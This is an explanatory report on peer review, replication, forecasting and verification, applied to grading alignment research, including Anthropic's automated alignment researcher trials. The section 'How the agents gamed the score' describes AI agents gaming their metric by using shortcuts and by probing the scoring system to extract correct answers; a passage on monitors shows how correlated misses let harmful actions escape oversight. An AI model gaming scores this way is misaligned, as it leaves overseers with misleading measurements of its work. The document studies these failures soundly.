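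Newer papers have similar problems. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports checks on 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Starting from the authors' final dataset, the checkers could fully reproduce 58% of the articles. Starting from the raw data, they could fully reproduce only 28%, because they had trouble reconstructing how the authors had cleaned the data and decided whom to exclude. In economics, *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) used an AI model to rerun the published code and data of 4,452 articles. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. Some of these may be trivial, but the number suggests that people who read a paper without running its code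 miss many discrepancies.

In SCORE, different measures of a paper's credibility were only weakly related to one another, so one check can't stand in for the rest. A paper whose numbers come out the same when recalculated has passed a useful test, but this is only weak evidence that the finding will appear in new data.

### Forecasting which findings will replicate

An "accept" verdict is little guide to how likely a finding is to be true, so several projects have asked people to estimate that likelihood. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a finding replicates, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the probability. *Predicting replicability* (Twardy, 2021) reports that markets correctly predicted the outcome for 73% of 103 findings, counting a price above one half as a prediction of success. Simple surveys did almost as well. Markets overestimated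 the replication rate by 14 percentage points and surveys by 12.

SCORE's forecasters produced similar results. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for 3,000 papers and checks them against 37 replications. One project, Replication Markets, used surveys and markets. Another, repliCATS, had small groups make private estimates, discuss them and then revise them. For a randomly chosen pair of findings, one that replicated and one that didn't, each method gave the replicated finding the higher forecast about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replication Markets classified 73% of the findings correctly and repliCATS 68%.

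These forecasters were distinguishing among papers that had all passed peer review, so they picked up information that acceptance doesn't convey. The comparison is a little unfair to reviewers, because editors also ask them about originality and importance. Part of the forecasters' skill may also be quite simple, since Twardy notes that the original study's p-value, the measure of how surprising its result would be if there were no effect, helps predict replication. A journal could get some of this benefit by asking reviewers for the probability that a result will replicate as well as a recommendation.

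Forecasters did less well in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), which covered well-known findings in social psychology and decision making. Market prices implied that 70% would replicate, and 57% did. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.43 for market prices and 0.26 for survey answers. With only 28 outcomes, the survey result is compatible with no relationship.

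Experience made no clear difference to how well participants predicted which claims in the COVID-19 preprints would replicate. After discussion, experienced participants classified 61% of the claims correctly and beginners 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. About 65% of the claims replicated, so predicting success every time would have been about as accurate as either group. Marcoci and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which highly published cancer researchers predicted the results of replications in mice. None of the five studies replicated, and the experts' predictions about statistical significance were right only 30% of the time. Five studies are very weak evidence, but they illustrate how optimism about published work can make experts less accurate than random guessing.

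Programs have had a mixed record too. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, found that SCORE's automated systems roughly matched the range of human judgements but couldn't tell findings that replicated from findings that didn't. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* describes a public contest that followed. Each team's score was the average squared gap between its forecasts and the outcomes, so lower scores were better and answering 50% every time would earn 0.25. None of the ten teams beat 0.25 in the first round, but all 15 did in the second. About 78% of the claims that the teams rated most likely to replicate did so, compared with 33% of those they rated least likely.

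The third round used claims from a different project, on health behaviour, and only eight of 15 teams beat the baseline. The teams could still separate stronger claims from weaker ones, but they were too confident about the claims they rated highest. Replications had succeeded slightly more than half the time in the earlier rounds but only 46% of the time in this one, so the teams may still have been expecting the earlier rate. With only 41 claims, the size of the drop is uncertain.

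### Grant scores and what the money produced

Grant reviewers also make predictions, since they judge research before anyone has done it. Researchers have disagreed about whether a single set of data from the US National Institutes of Health shows that reviewers' scores predict the results.

Danielle Li and Leila Agha, in *Big names or big ideas* (2015), examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. This held after they controlled for the applicant's earlier publications, past grants and institution, so reviewers seemed to see something in the proposals that the applicant's record didn't reveal.

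Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall replied in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) with a reanalysis of the 102,740 grants in the best-scoring fifth. They found that the scores hardly distinguished more productive grants from less productive ones. They argued that this was the relevant range because NIH success rates had often fallen to about 10% and panels had to choose among applications that were nearly all good.

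Both can be right. Li and Agha measured the average difference between better-scored and worse-scored grants, and in a very large sample a modest average difference is easy to see. Fang and colleagues asked how much a score says about an individual grant. Suppose, for illustration, that scores and later productivity both follow a bell curve and have a correlation *r*. The chance that the better-scored of two randomly chosen grants also turns out more productive is then

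$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

With a correlation of 0.15, this comes to 55%. Scores like that would be of some use to a funder choosing thousands of grants, but almost none to an official choosing between two proposals.

Restricting the analysis to the best-scored grants also weakens any correlation, as may have happened with scores and citations at NeurIPS. Neither side could observe what the rejected applicants would have achieved with the money. Both sides measured publications and citations, but a mistaken finding can be published and cited as easily as a correct one. So grant scores probably predict later influence slightly, but these data don't show whether they predict if the findings are correct.

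### When expert judgement deserves trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, offers an explanation for why expert judgement is excellent in some occupations and poor in others. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the mistakes of confident experts, while Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions in seconds. They agreed that good intuitive judgement depends on two conditions. The cues an expert can see must be reliably connected to what happens next, and the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those patterns.

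Chess players and firefighters meet both conditions fairly well. People who pick shares or forecast politics decades ahead don't, however intelligent they are, because the events they try to predict follow few stable patterns. Feedback can be missing even where patterns exist. Kahneman and Klein contrast anaesthetists, who soon see how a patient responds, with radiologists, who may hear little about whether their diagnoses were right. They also warn that experts' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, since people can feel equally sure whether or not the two conditions are met.

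Peer review partly meets the first condition, because some flaws have a recognisable form. Biased randomisation is one, and it was the error the *BMJ*'s reviewers found most often. Weak statistical evidence is another pattern reviewers can use. Peer review hardly meets the second condition, because a reviewer who approves a paper usually never learns whether the finding was true, and any replication may come years later. This lack of feedback would explain why seniority doesn't predict good reviewing and why experienced forecasters did no better than beginners on the preprints. They had judged more papers but had rarely found out whether they were right.

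If this is the right explanation, feedback should improve the forecasts. Twardy thought that 80% to 90% accuracy should be possible, partly because the early markets ran only once and gave traders no chance to learn from their mistakes. The larger Replication Markets project, which Twardy led, still reached only 73%. The automated contest is a little more encouraging, since the teams improved a good deal in the second round, when they had more outcomes to learn from. But the number of teams also rose from ten to fifteen, and AI models improved between the rounds, so feedback may not explain the improvement.

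### How far this carries over to alignment

The replication rates, including the 49% for social science papers, are weak evidence of how many alignment findings would replicate. Many of the studies that failed to replicate tested for small effects in people, who are expensive to recruit and differ a great deal. An alignment researcher can often run the same test on the same model thousands of times, and anyone with the code and the model can repeat it.

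The planted-error trials probably carry over better. They measured how many mistakes busy people notice when they read a report without redoing the work, much as reviewers of alignment papers do. Medical reviewers even had some advantages. Randomised trials follow well-established rules, so experts could agree on which planted flaws counted as major. There are fewer such rules for judging whether a test of a model's honesty is well designed, and reviewers of AI-written work may face unfamiliar mistakes. However, an alignment reviewer who runs the code can find errors that reading alone would not reveal.

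The bias towards positive results is also a concern for alignment research, although none of these trials tested reviewers on safety papers. The positive paper in Emerson's trial reported that a treatment worked, much as an alignment paper might report that a new training method removes deception. Reviewers of the alignment paper may have a stronger reason to hope the result is true if their employer wants to release the model. A developer could test for this bias by giving reviewers two versions of a safety report with the same methods and planted errors, but with reassuring results in only one.

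Some parts of alignment could meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions better than psychology does. A researcher who predicts whether a training change will make a model cheat less often can find out within days. After a few hundred such predictions, a laboratory would know whose forecasts to trust on that kind of question, and the forecasters would have had a chance to improve. But the patterns also have to last, and what works on one generation of models may not work on the next. The contest's teams similarly became overconfident when the claims came from a new project.

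Researchers can't get such practice at assessing the overall safety of much more capable systems, because there will be few of these assessments and feedback may not come until it is too late. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals who have real skill at some of their tasks but not others, and who may not know which are which. An alignment researcher with an excellent record of predicting benchmark scores could, without knowing it, lack the skill to judge whether the benchmark measures honesty.

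## Do alignment researchers agree on what good alignment work is?

There is little direct evidence about how alignment researchers judge one another's work. A small group has independently rated a set of short arguments, a few organisers have described how their reviews went, and researchers have said publicly which kinds of work they think are worth doing. All of this is much smaller in scale and less rigorous than the NeurIPS experiments.

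### Rival ideas of good work

Some of the disagreement is between academics and people who came to alignment by other routes. *Proceedings of ILIAD*, a 2025 report by the organisers of an alignment conference, lists complaints from both sides. Some academics find alignment work sloppy, ignorant of earlier literature and prone to reinventing known ideas. Some alignment researchers find academic work slow, incremental and unwilling to face the hard problems. The organisers think both sets of complaints contain a lot of truth but are often aimed at the wrong targets. The two groups of critics would rank a careful paper on a minor problem and a rough paper on a central one in opposite orders.

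Researchers also disagree about the value of work that improves an alignment score. Leike thinks the best way forward is to make alignment measurable, and Anthropic's trials of automated researchers follow that approach. The Alignment Journal, a new journal for the field, has nearly the opposite priorities. Its editors look for claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as theorems, formal frameworks or precise conceptual arguments. They intend to decline benchmark papers without review, along with "unprincipled training techniques evaluated primarily by performance". The training methods that Anthropic's agents found in August 2026 would probably count as such techniques.

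Scores make progress easy to check, but the journal's editors want results that could apply to future superintelligent systems. A general theory might apply to those systems better than a method tuned on today's models, though the theory is harder to verify.

People disagree about interpretability in a similar way. Yudkowsky trusts people to judge its results, but the journal's editors will decline papers that report what someone found inside a model without making a formal claim about what such findings can establish.

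The journal's editors may think better of work outside its scope than their rules suggest. The ILIAD organisers, whose conference gave rise to the journal, said they generally avoid subjects that other journals already review well, and gave almost all interpretability as an example. Still, two graders who held these two views would rank the same papers very differently, even if they agreed about which results were correct. Bowkis and colleagues count choosing between research directions among the hard-to-supervise tasks. A panel drawn from only one of these camps could agree closely about directions and still be wrong.

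### Several people rating the same arguments

The best figures on agreement come from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025). Carlsmith notes that the difficulty with conceptual questions lies in the tools people have for evaluating the work. The paper starts from the idea that people can often agree about how good an argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion. For example, philosophers have settled few of their major debates, but both sides often accept that a particular objection is important.

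Each item in the dataset pairs a text that defends a position with a critique of it. Raters score the critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. The most important are centrality (how much the attacked point matters to the position), strength (how well the critique attacks that point), and an overall score. In one example, a critic objects that approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, still forces them to think strategically. Four raters gave this critique strength scores from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35.

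To test agreement, four to six people rated each of 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores. They then discussed their differences in seven or eight hours of meetings, with instructions not to change a score just because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues measured how far each person's ratings were from the group's final average, combining the scales into one number with half the weight on the overall score.

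| Ratings of the 52 critiques | Average distance from the group's final average |
|---|---|
| Individual raters, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual raters, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5, the best AI model tested | 0.169 |

Raters' individual ratings before discussion were fairly close to the eventual consensus, although this comparison slightly overstates the agreement because each person's final ratings form part of the average. Discussion settled most of the large differences, leaving no two raters more than 0.3 apart. In one case, raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was true still largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

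Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters still found each other's reading of the text implausible. Another was about how compelling a thought experiment was, and the third was about whether the position already accounted for the objection. Across the dataset, differences of interpretation were the most common source of persistent disagreement, ahead of differences in philosophical outlook. For example, one critique relied on a moral theory that many people find intuitive but that faces well-known objections. The raters had to decide whether to judge the critique as it stood or count those objections against it, and they didn't always agree.

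One rater's recheck of her own scores suggests that a good part of the disagreement in this kind of task comes from first-pass mistakes rather than different priorities. Emery Cooper rechecked most of her scores before seeing anyone else's, and her average distance from the final consensus fell from 0.123 to 0.077, a drop of more than a third. She had AI models' verdicts to hand but thought they helped little compared with simply checking again. But she is only one rater, and she had made many of her first ratings under earlier versions of the scoring guide.

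The close agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than it looks. Panels of NIH grant reviewers also reached consensus after discussion, but different panels reached different conclusions. Cooper and colleagues assembled only one panel, mostly from their own team, and accept that other raters might have produced different results.

The dataset has since grown. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe 1,461 critiques with 2,140 ratings. They estimate that a perfect judge would score only about 85 out of 100 against the human ratings, because those ratings contain errors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that this corresponds to a correlation of 0.85. If the errors are independent, a second set of equally noisy ratings would have a correlation with the first of about

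$$0.85^2 \approx 0.72$$

That is much higher than the average of 0.34 for single reviewers of journal manuscripts. But the critiques probably vary more in quality than most journals' submissions do. Many of the AI-written ones are weak, and the team's long ones are almost always strong, which makes it easier for raters to agree on the order. Cooper also rated all but 16 of the critiques herself, so most of the dataset records one person's judgement.

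These items are also much smaller than pieces of research. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* reports that rating a short item takes 5 to 15 minutes, and that only a small minority of items in the first release dealt with subjects such as AI safety and decision theory. The results suggest that careful people can agree on whether one objection damages one position. A safety assessment has to weigh many such arguments and reach a conclusion, and Cooper and colleagues designed their ratings to avoid that step.

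### How the field reviews its work now

The founders of the Alignment Journal find fault with each kind of venue that publishes alignment papers. They say that established journals are slow, expensive and conservative, and often lack knowledge of the alignment literature and the problems behind it. Machine-learning conferences are faster and publish some strong alignment work, but the founders think they put too much weight on short-term gains in capability and rely on a limited pool of hurried reviewers with little reason to review well.

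Workshops sometimes attract good papers but filter submissions poorly, and a workshop paper does little for an academic career. Much of the remaining work appears as preprints, reports from research organisations and posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. Researchers can publish this work immediately. A few papers get intense scrutiny, but the rest may get no careful expert reading because attention goes to whatever is popular.

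Popularity doesn't guarantee a close reading either. A commenter on *Review AI alignment posts* considered extending the yearly review on the forum LessWrong to alignment research. The commenter predicted, without much confidence, that the reviews wouldn't engage well with details, partly because typical commenters didn't seem to know enough to judge the details of machine learning papers.

These are the opinions of people who work in the field, and the founders have an interest in showing that the field needs their journal. Their account of their own first attempt at peer review is harder to dismiss, because it reflects badly on them. After the first ILIAD conference in 2024, the organisers randomly assigned each author two workshop papers to review. *Proceedings of ILIAD* reports that people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Publishing nine papers took more than eight months,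 and the organisers found it harder than expected to apply a consistent standard.

### A journal designed around reviewers

The Alignment Journal is designed in response to that experience. Editors will look for reviewers across the research community and in neighbouring fields, and will invite at most one of the people an author suggests. The journal will also announce which papers are under review so that interested researchers can volunteer. Because a young field has no large database of past reviewers, the founders are building AI tools to suggest candidates, and poor suggestions should do little harm because editors can ignore them.

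Reviewers will be paid, probably $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one possible scheme, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, and a bonus for finishing early. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week before the deadline, would earn $600. The founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable because they estimate that a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. Reviewing would then cost 1.5% to 6% as much as the research. That is somewhat more than Leike's estimate for NeurIPS, where reviewing takes roughly one hundredth of the effort of the research.

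The most unusual feature is the reviewer abstract, a short public guide to each accepted paper by someone who reviewed it. It explains what the paper contributes, where it is weak and who should read it, most of which readers couldn't learn from acceptance alone. An anonymous reviewer of John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson's paper on randomly initialised neural networks wrote that the main result was a fairly straightforward extension of known results but still useful. Daniel Herrmann, who reviewed a paper on decision theory by Abram Demski, warned that its theorems rest on strong assumptions. He added that decision theories are hard to evaluate because many methods of evaluation presuppose answers to the questions in dispute, which also explains why conceptual work is hard to grade.

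Review will be semi-confidential. Reviewers will know who the authors are, but authors won't learn who the reviewers are during the review, and the discussion will stay private so that people can speak frankly. If the editors accept a paper, they will normally publish the reviewers' names. If they reject it, the authors can make the discussion public, but the reviewers will remain anonymous.

### What the trial showed

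In 2025, the founders tried reviewer abstracts and paid reviewing on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, the second ILIAD conference. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for writing the abstract, and estimated the total at about $850 per paper. They had worried that authors and reviewers would argue over the abstracts, but there was very little conflict. The first reports came in promptly, but the follow-up replies were slow. The founders suspect that paying for the whole conversation instead of just the first report would help, though they can't separate the effect of payment from the effect of the conference deadline.

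When the founders described the trial, they hadn't yet paid the reviewers or surveyed anyone about the experience. The trial shows that the process is workable and that authors will accept public criticism alongside their papers. The founders gave no figures on whether reviewers agreed or how many errors they caught, so we can't tell from the trial whether paid and matched reviewers grade more reliably than others.

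As of its most recent announcement, the Alignment Journal had eight senior editors, seven advisers and funding for its first year. It was inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

### Which faults the design can fix

Matching reviewers to papers should correct the worst fault of the first proceedings, which was that people reviewed subjects they didn't know. Payment gives reviewers a reason to read closely, and every paper sent for review will get expert attention whether or not it is popular. Reviewer abstracts preserve disagreements and reservations that an acceptance alone would hide, at least for the papers that get in.

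These measures may do less to make reviewers agree. Specialists who reviewed Norwegian grant applications disagreed with one another slightly more than general panel members did, so better matching won't necessarily bring scores closer together. Payment helps most with carelessness, which doesn't seem to be the main reason that conference reviewers disagree. The journal asks reviewers to judge a paper's value as well as its correctness and insight. A paper passes only if it deserves some researchers' attention ahead of anything else they could be reading. Reviewers who disagree about what the field needs will judge this differently.

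Other faults come from the state of the field. The Alignment Journal notes that alignment draws on subjects from machine learning to philosophy and has few settled conventions about method, so the journal can't simply borrow other journals' checks. Paying reviewers doesn't produce experts where there are none, or help reviewers find out years later whether an argument they approved was sound. The founders admit that a reviewer could still unfairly get a good paper rejected without being identified. Authors may also withdraw a paper if they can't accept its reviewer abstract, so editors will look for compromise wording, which could soften some criticism.

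The journal is well placed to collect evidence that the field lacks by sending some papers to two separate sets of reviewers, as NeurIPS did. At $3,000 a paper, duplicating the reviews of 30 papers would cost about $90,000. A sample this small would give only a rough estimate of agreement, and the second set of reviews would use up scarce expert time, but the field does not yet have even a rough estimate.

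### Whether a score means the same in every area

Until there is better evidence from within the field, conference scores are the obvious substitute. But reviewers in different research areas may use the same scale differently, so the scores may be of little use for comparing a safety paper with a paper on another subject.

*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2026. It compared acceptance rates across topics for papers with almost the same average score. Among papers scoring about 5 out of 10, the five most favoured topics had an average acceptance rate of 52.6%, and the five least favoured had 6.6%.

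This contrast exaggerates the usual difference because it compares the extremes of 55 topics. It also pools six years, and the score needed for acceptance fell sharply towards the end of that period, so a topic that was popular in 2026 could look favoured just because most of its papers were submitted when the required score was lower. Within 2026 alone, the acceptance rates of two topics typically differed by about 6 percentage points at that score, and some of that difference is chance. If two topics each had 100 such papers and the same true acceptance rate of 30%, their observed rates would still differ by more than 4 points about half the time.

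Xu and colleagues tested all the topics together and found that topic helped predict acceptance even after controlling for score and year. Chance alone would produce a result this strong about 0.5% to 3% of the time, depending on the method. The effect is probably real, but it looks modest for most pairs of topics.

The cause is unclear. Adjusting for each area's average score and spread left 79% of the variation in acceptance rates, so more generous scoring in some communities isn't the whole explanation. Reviewers' stated confidence didn't explain it either. Area chairs may know something that the scores don't reflect, in which case some of the differences are justified. In 2026, the acceptance rate was 32.5% for fast-growing topics and 24.6% for declining ones, although their median scores were almost the same.

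Any conclusion about alignment is an inference from this general pattern. One of the fast-growing topics, reducing the false statements that language models make, is close to alignment. In 2025, 41.0% of its papers were accepted, compared with a conference average of 32.2%, but in 2026 the two rates were almost equal. Two years of data on one topic are too little to show whether safety papers are more or less likely to be accepted at a given score, and conceptual papers may fare differently from experimental ones.

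A developer who trained a grader on conference scores from many areas could still unknowingly teach it a mixture of standards. Xu and colleagues mention a possible remedy in which reviewers from different areas score some of the same papers, and the results are used to make their scales comparable. For alignment, those reviewers would need to include people who value benchmark results and people who want general theory. Their scores would show how far apart their standards are, but the developer would still have to decide which standard to train on.

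## Which claims can be settled by a proof checker, a rerun or a score?

Researchers who disagree about what the field needs can still agree that a proof is valid, or that code produces the number its author reported. A machine or a repeated experiment can settle such claims without a panel of reviewers. But most alignment papers also make claims that these checks don't cover, so a grader has to know what a successful check has established.

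### What a proof checker guarantees

A mathematician reading an ordinary proof has to decide which of the missing steps are obvious, but a formal proof includes every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof reduces an argument to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which takes so many steps that people use a computer to check them. Lean is the most popular program among mathematicians for doing this. They write the definitions, the statement and the proof in Lean's programming language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows.

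Formal proofs used to take too much labour to be a practical way of grading research. One for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that an AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

A month later, OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation would do (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). It implies that for many optimisation problems, beating a standard approximation method even slightly is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

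The proof came with Lean code. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She called the central construction "alien craziness" and complained that the paper's citations were often irrelevant and that it used earlier results without explaining how they got round known obstacles.

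A referee would have had good reason to send that paper back, yet people could know the theorem was true before anyone understood why. Bowkis and colleagues worry that some arguments about aligning superintelligence will be too hard for people to evaluate. If such an argument is a mathematical proof, a proof checker removes much of the difficulty, because it can check a strange proof as easily as a familiar one.

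OpenAI published 722 papers in the same release, and about 45% of them came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. The rest had no such check, and OpenAI soon withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, who found several papers too vague to count as proofs and so couldn't point to a specific flaw in them.

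### Whether it is the right theorem

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but somebody has to confirm that this is the statement in the paper. In Buzzard's example, a programmer might express Fermat's Last Theorem by writing that if *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

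People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more worrying, since Lean will accept a correct proof of it. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. In one case, the paper is about a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only one of the paper's corollaries.

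A committee of physicists encountered a subtler version of the problem when it reviewed OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, the kind of theory physicists use to describe nuclear forces. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, say that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. It also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited earlier work, a fault that proof checkers don't detect.

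Reading the statement can be a large job. A recent attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Lean's standard library. AI can help with the reading. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool that retrieves a short list of Lean statements and uses a language model to judge whether any of them matches the one in the paper. But the model can judge wrongly, so this part of the task again depends on a fallible grader. Johan Commelin, who directs the organisation that maintains Lean's library, told Quanta Magazine that human experts need to read the code.

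Lean can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that let the security company derive a contradiction, from which it could prove anything. Lean's developers fixed part of the problem within about three hours and the rest within five days. A careful user could also have spotted the false proof, because Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on. The list for this one included an extra axiom, a sign that the proof relied on Lean's compiler as well as its usual rules.

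Users also have to run the check themselves, or trust someone who has. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines about Fermat's Last Theorem, and he wouldn't vouch for them until Anthropic lent him a much larger machine. Even so, checking the statement, the axioms and the computer's result is much less work for a reviewer than checking every step of the argument.

### From a theorem to a real AI system

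Even when the formal statement matches the paper exactly, an alignment theorem may not apply to any real system. Suppose a developer uses three monitors to watch an AI agent, and each monitor misses a share *m* of the agent's harmful actions. If the monitors' mistakes are independent, the share that all three miss is

$$m \times m \times m = m^3$$

If three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and their misses are independent, only one harmful action in a thousand would escape all three. Lean could easily verify this. But if the monitors are copies of one model and all overlook the same actions, 10% would escape, a hundred times as many. The theorem would still be true, but it wouldn't apply to these monitors because their misses aren't independent.

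The definitions can be wrong too. A theorem about honesty needs a mathematical definition of honesty, for example that a model's answers always match an internal variable representing what it believes. Researchers may be unable to find such a variable in a real network. The Yang–Mills committee could write better tests because physicists have a fairly precise idea of what they mean by Yang–Mills theory, but nobody has a comparably precise account of honesty in a language model.

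Formalising an alignment argument would still be useful, because Lean rejects any proof that relies on an unstated assumption. In the example, the theorem would have to state that the monitors' mistakes are independent. A reviewer could then skip the algebra and ask whether they really are, which an experiment can test.

### Running an experiment again

Rerunning the original code on the original data shows whether an experiment gave the reported numbers. In alignment research, this often takes little computing time. In Anthropic's August 2026 trial, for example, each training method took about half an hour on a single graphics processor, and the team published its code. Repeated runs also show how much of a result was luck, since training involves random choices that can change a method's score.

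Testing the finding on other models or tasks answers the harder question of how widely it holds. Two published methods for making models less sycophantic have been tested this way, though neither test exactly repeated the original experiment.

In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues reported that training models on simple synthetic examples made them less sycophantic. The agents in Anthropic's August trial built on this idea, almost always by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The model trained with their top-scoring method did better than the untrained model on a sycophancy test that the agents had never seen, and the improvement carried over to a model twice the size. The central finding therefore held in newer models and with a somewhat different method. It is less clear how much the idea can achieve, since the best of more than 200 attempts closed only 26% of the gap to a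 perfect score, the smallest improvement on any of the trial's ten problems.

The other method is consistency training, which teaches a model to answer a question the same way whether or not the user applies pressure. Alex Irpan and colleagues reported in 2025 that it reduced sycophancy and made models harder to "jailbreak", or trick into helping with something harmful. For one small model, the share of answers that avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to about 62%, while its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed. In 2026 David Africa and Arathi Mani found that the same kind of training can strengthen a model's existing misaligned tendencies. One possible reason is that the model learns from its own answers, so the training reinforces bad answers if the model already gives them.

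The later result weakens the case for consistency training as a general remedy, though it doesn't overturn the original measurements. In response, when Chen and colleagues used an AI agent to train a more advanced model, they had the agent work on all ten problems at once and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. Consistency training still did well against deception in their trial of small models, where the best human idea and the best method from an agent both used a version of it. Anyone who wants to use it on a new model has to judge which of these cases the model resembles, or run the test again.

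### Nine agents and one score

In Anthropic's first trial of automated researchers, in April 2026, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. Their score was the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weaker one and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on the correct answers. In the main task, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer.

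Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to start, and they shared their findings in a forum. Their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap, at a total cost of about $18,000.

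This is a large improvement, but the agents worked for a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would work 112. The agents could also submit their predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues accept that this made their test set more like practice material, so the final score probably overstates the method's performance somewhat.

Tests on other tasks are better evidence. The researchers took the agents' two best methods and applied them to judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the results:

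| | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second-best method | 0.75 | Worse than the weak teacher |

The best method was clearly useful beyond the original data, since even its programming score was about twice that of the human-tuned methods. The second-best method relied heavily on what the strong model could already do without training, and that model was much weaker at judging programs than mathematics.

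Success on small models did not carry over to a commercial one. The researchers tried one of the leading methods, which had scored 0.78 on the chat data, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which was within random variation. They suspect that their way of extracting the model's own judgements was too simple. Because they tried only once, it is unclear whether the idea fails on larger models or only this version of it does.

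### How the agents gamed the score

Some agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model always choose that answer. In programming, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others worked out which AI model had written each solution and which models were right more often.

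Agents also used the scoring system to find the correct answers. An agent would change its prediction for one question, leave the others alone and see whether the score went up. By doing this for the questions it was least sure about, it could learn the answers without improving its method. When submissions were limited, the agents used them more carefully, so the limit made a real difference only at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

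The researchers detected and disqualified these entries, but some of the shortcuts had also passed a standard safeguard, a second set of questions chosen to differ from the first. In programming, for example, the second set had harder problems but the same patterns, so the shortcuts still worked. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets, so the transfer results matter more than the 0.97.

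### Ten alignment failures

The August trial applied the approach to actual misbehaviour, with agents running the newer Claude Opus 4.8. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give the full design in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a more guarded version of their report on the trial. For each of ten failures, they chose three to five public benchmarks and a small model that did badly on them. Five agents then worked on the failure for up to 48 hours.

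An agent's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect score that its method closed. If the model started at 0.6 and rose to 0.9, the method had closed 75% of the gap. To combine *k* benchmarks, Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean:

$$\text{overall score} = \sqrt[k]{c_1 \times c_2 \times \cdots \times c_k}$$

Here each *c* is the share closed on one benchmark. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% would have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of only 43%. A method that made no improvement on at least one benchmark scored zero overall, so an agent couldn't do well by concentrating on the easiest one.

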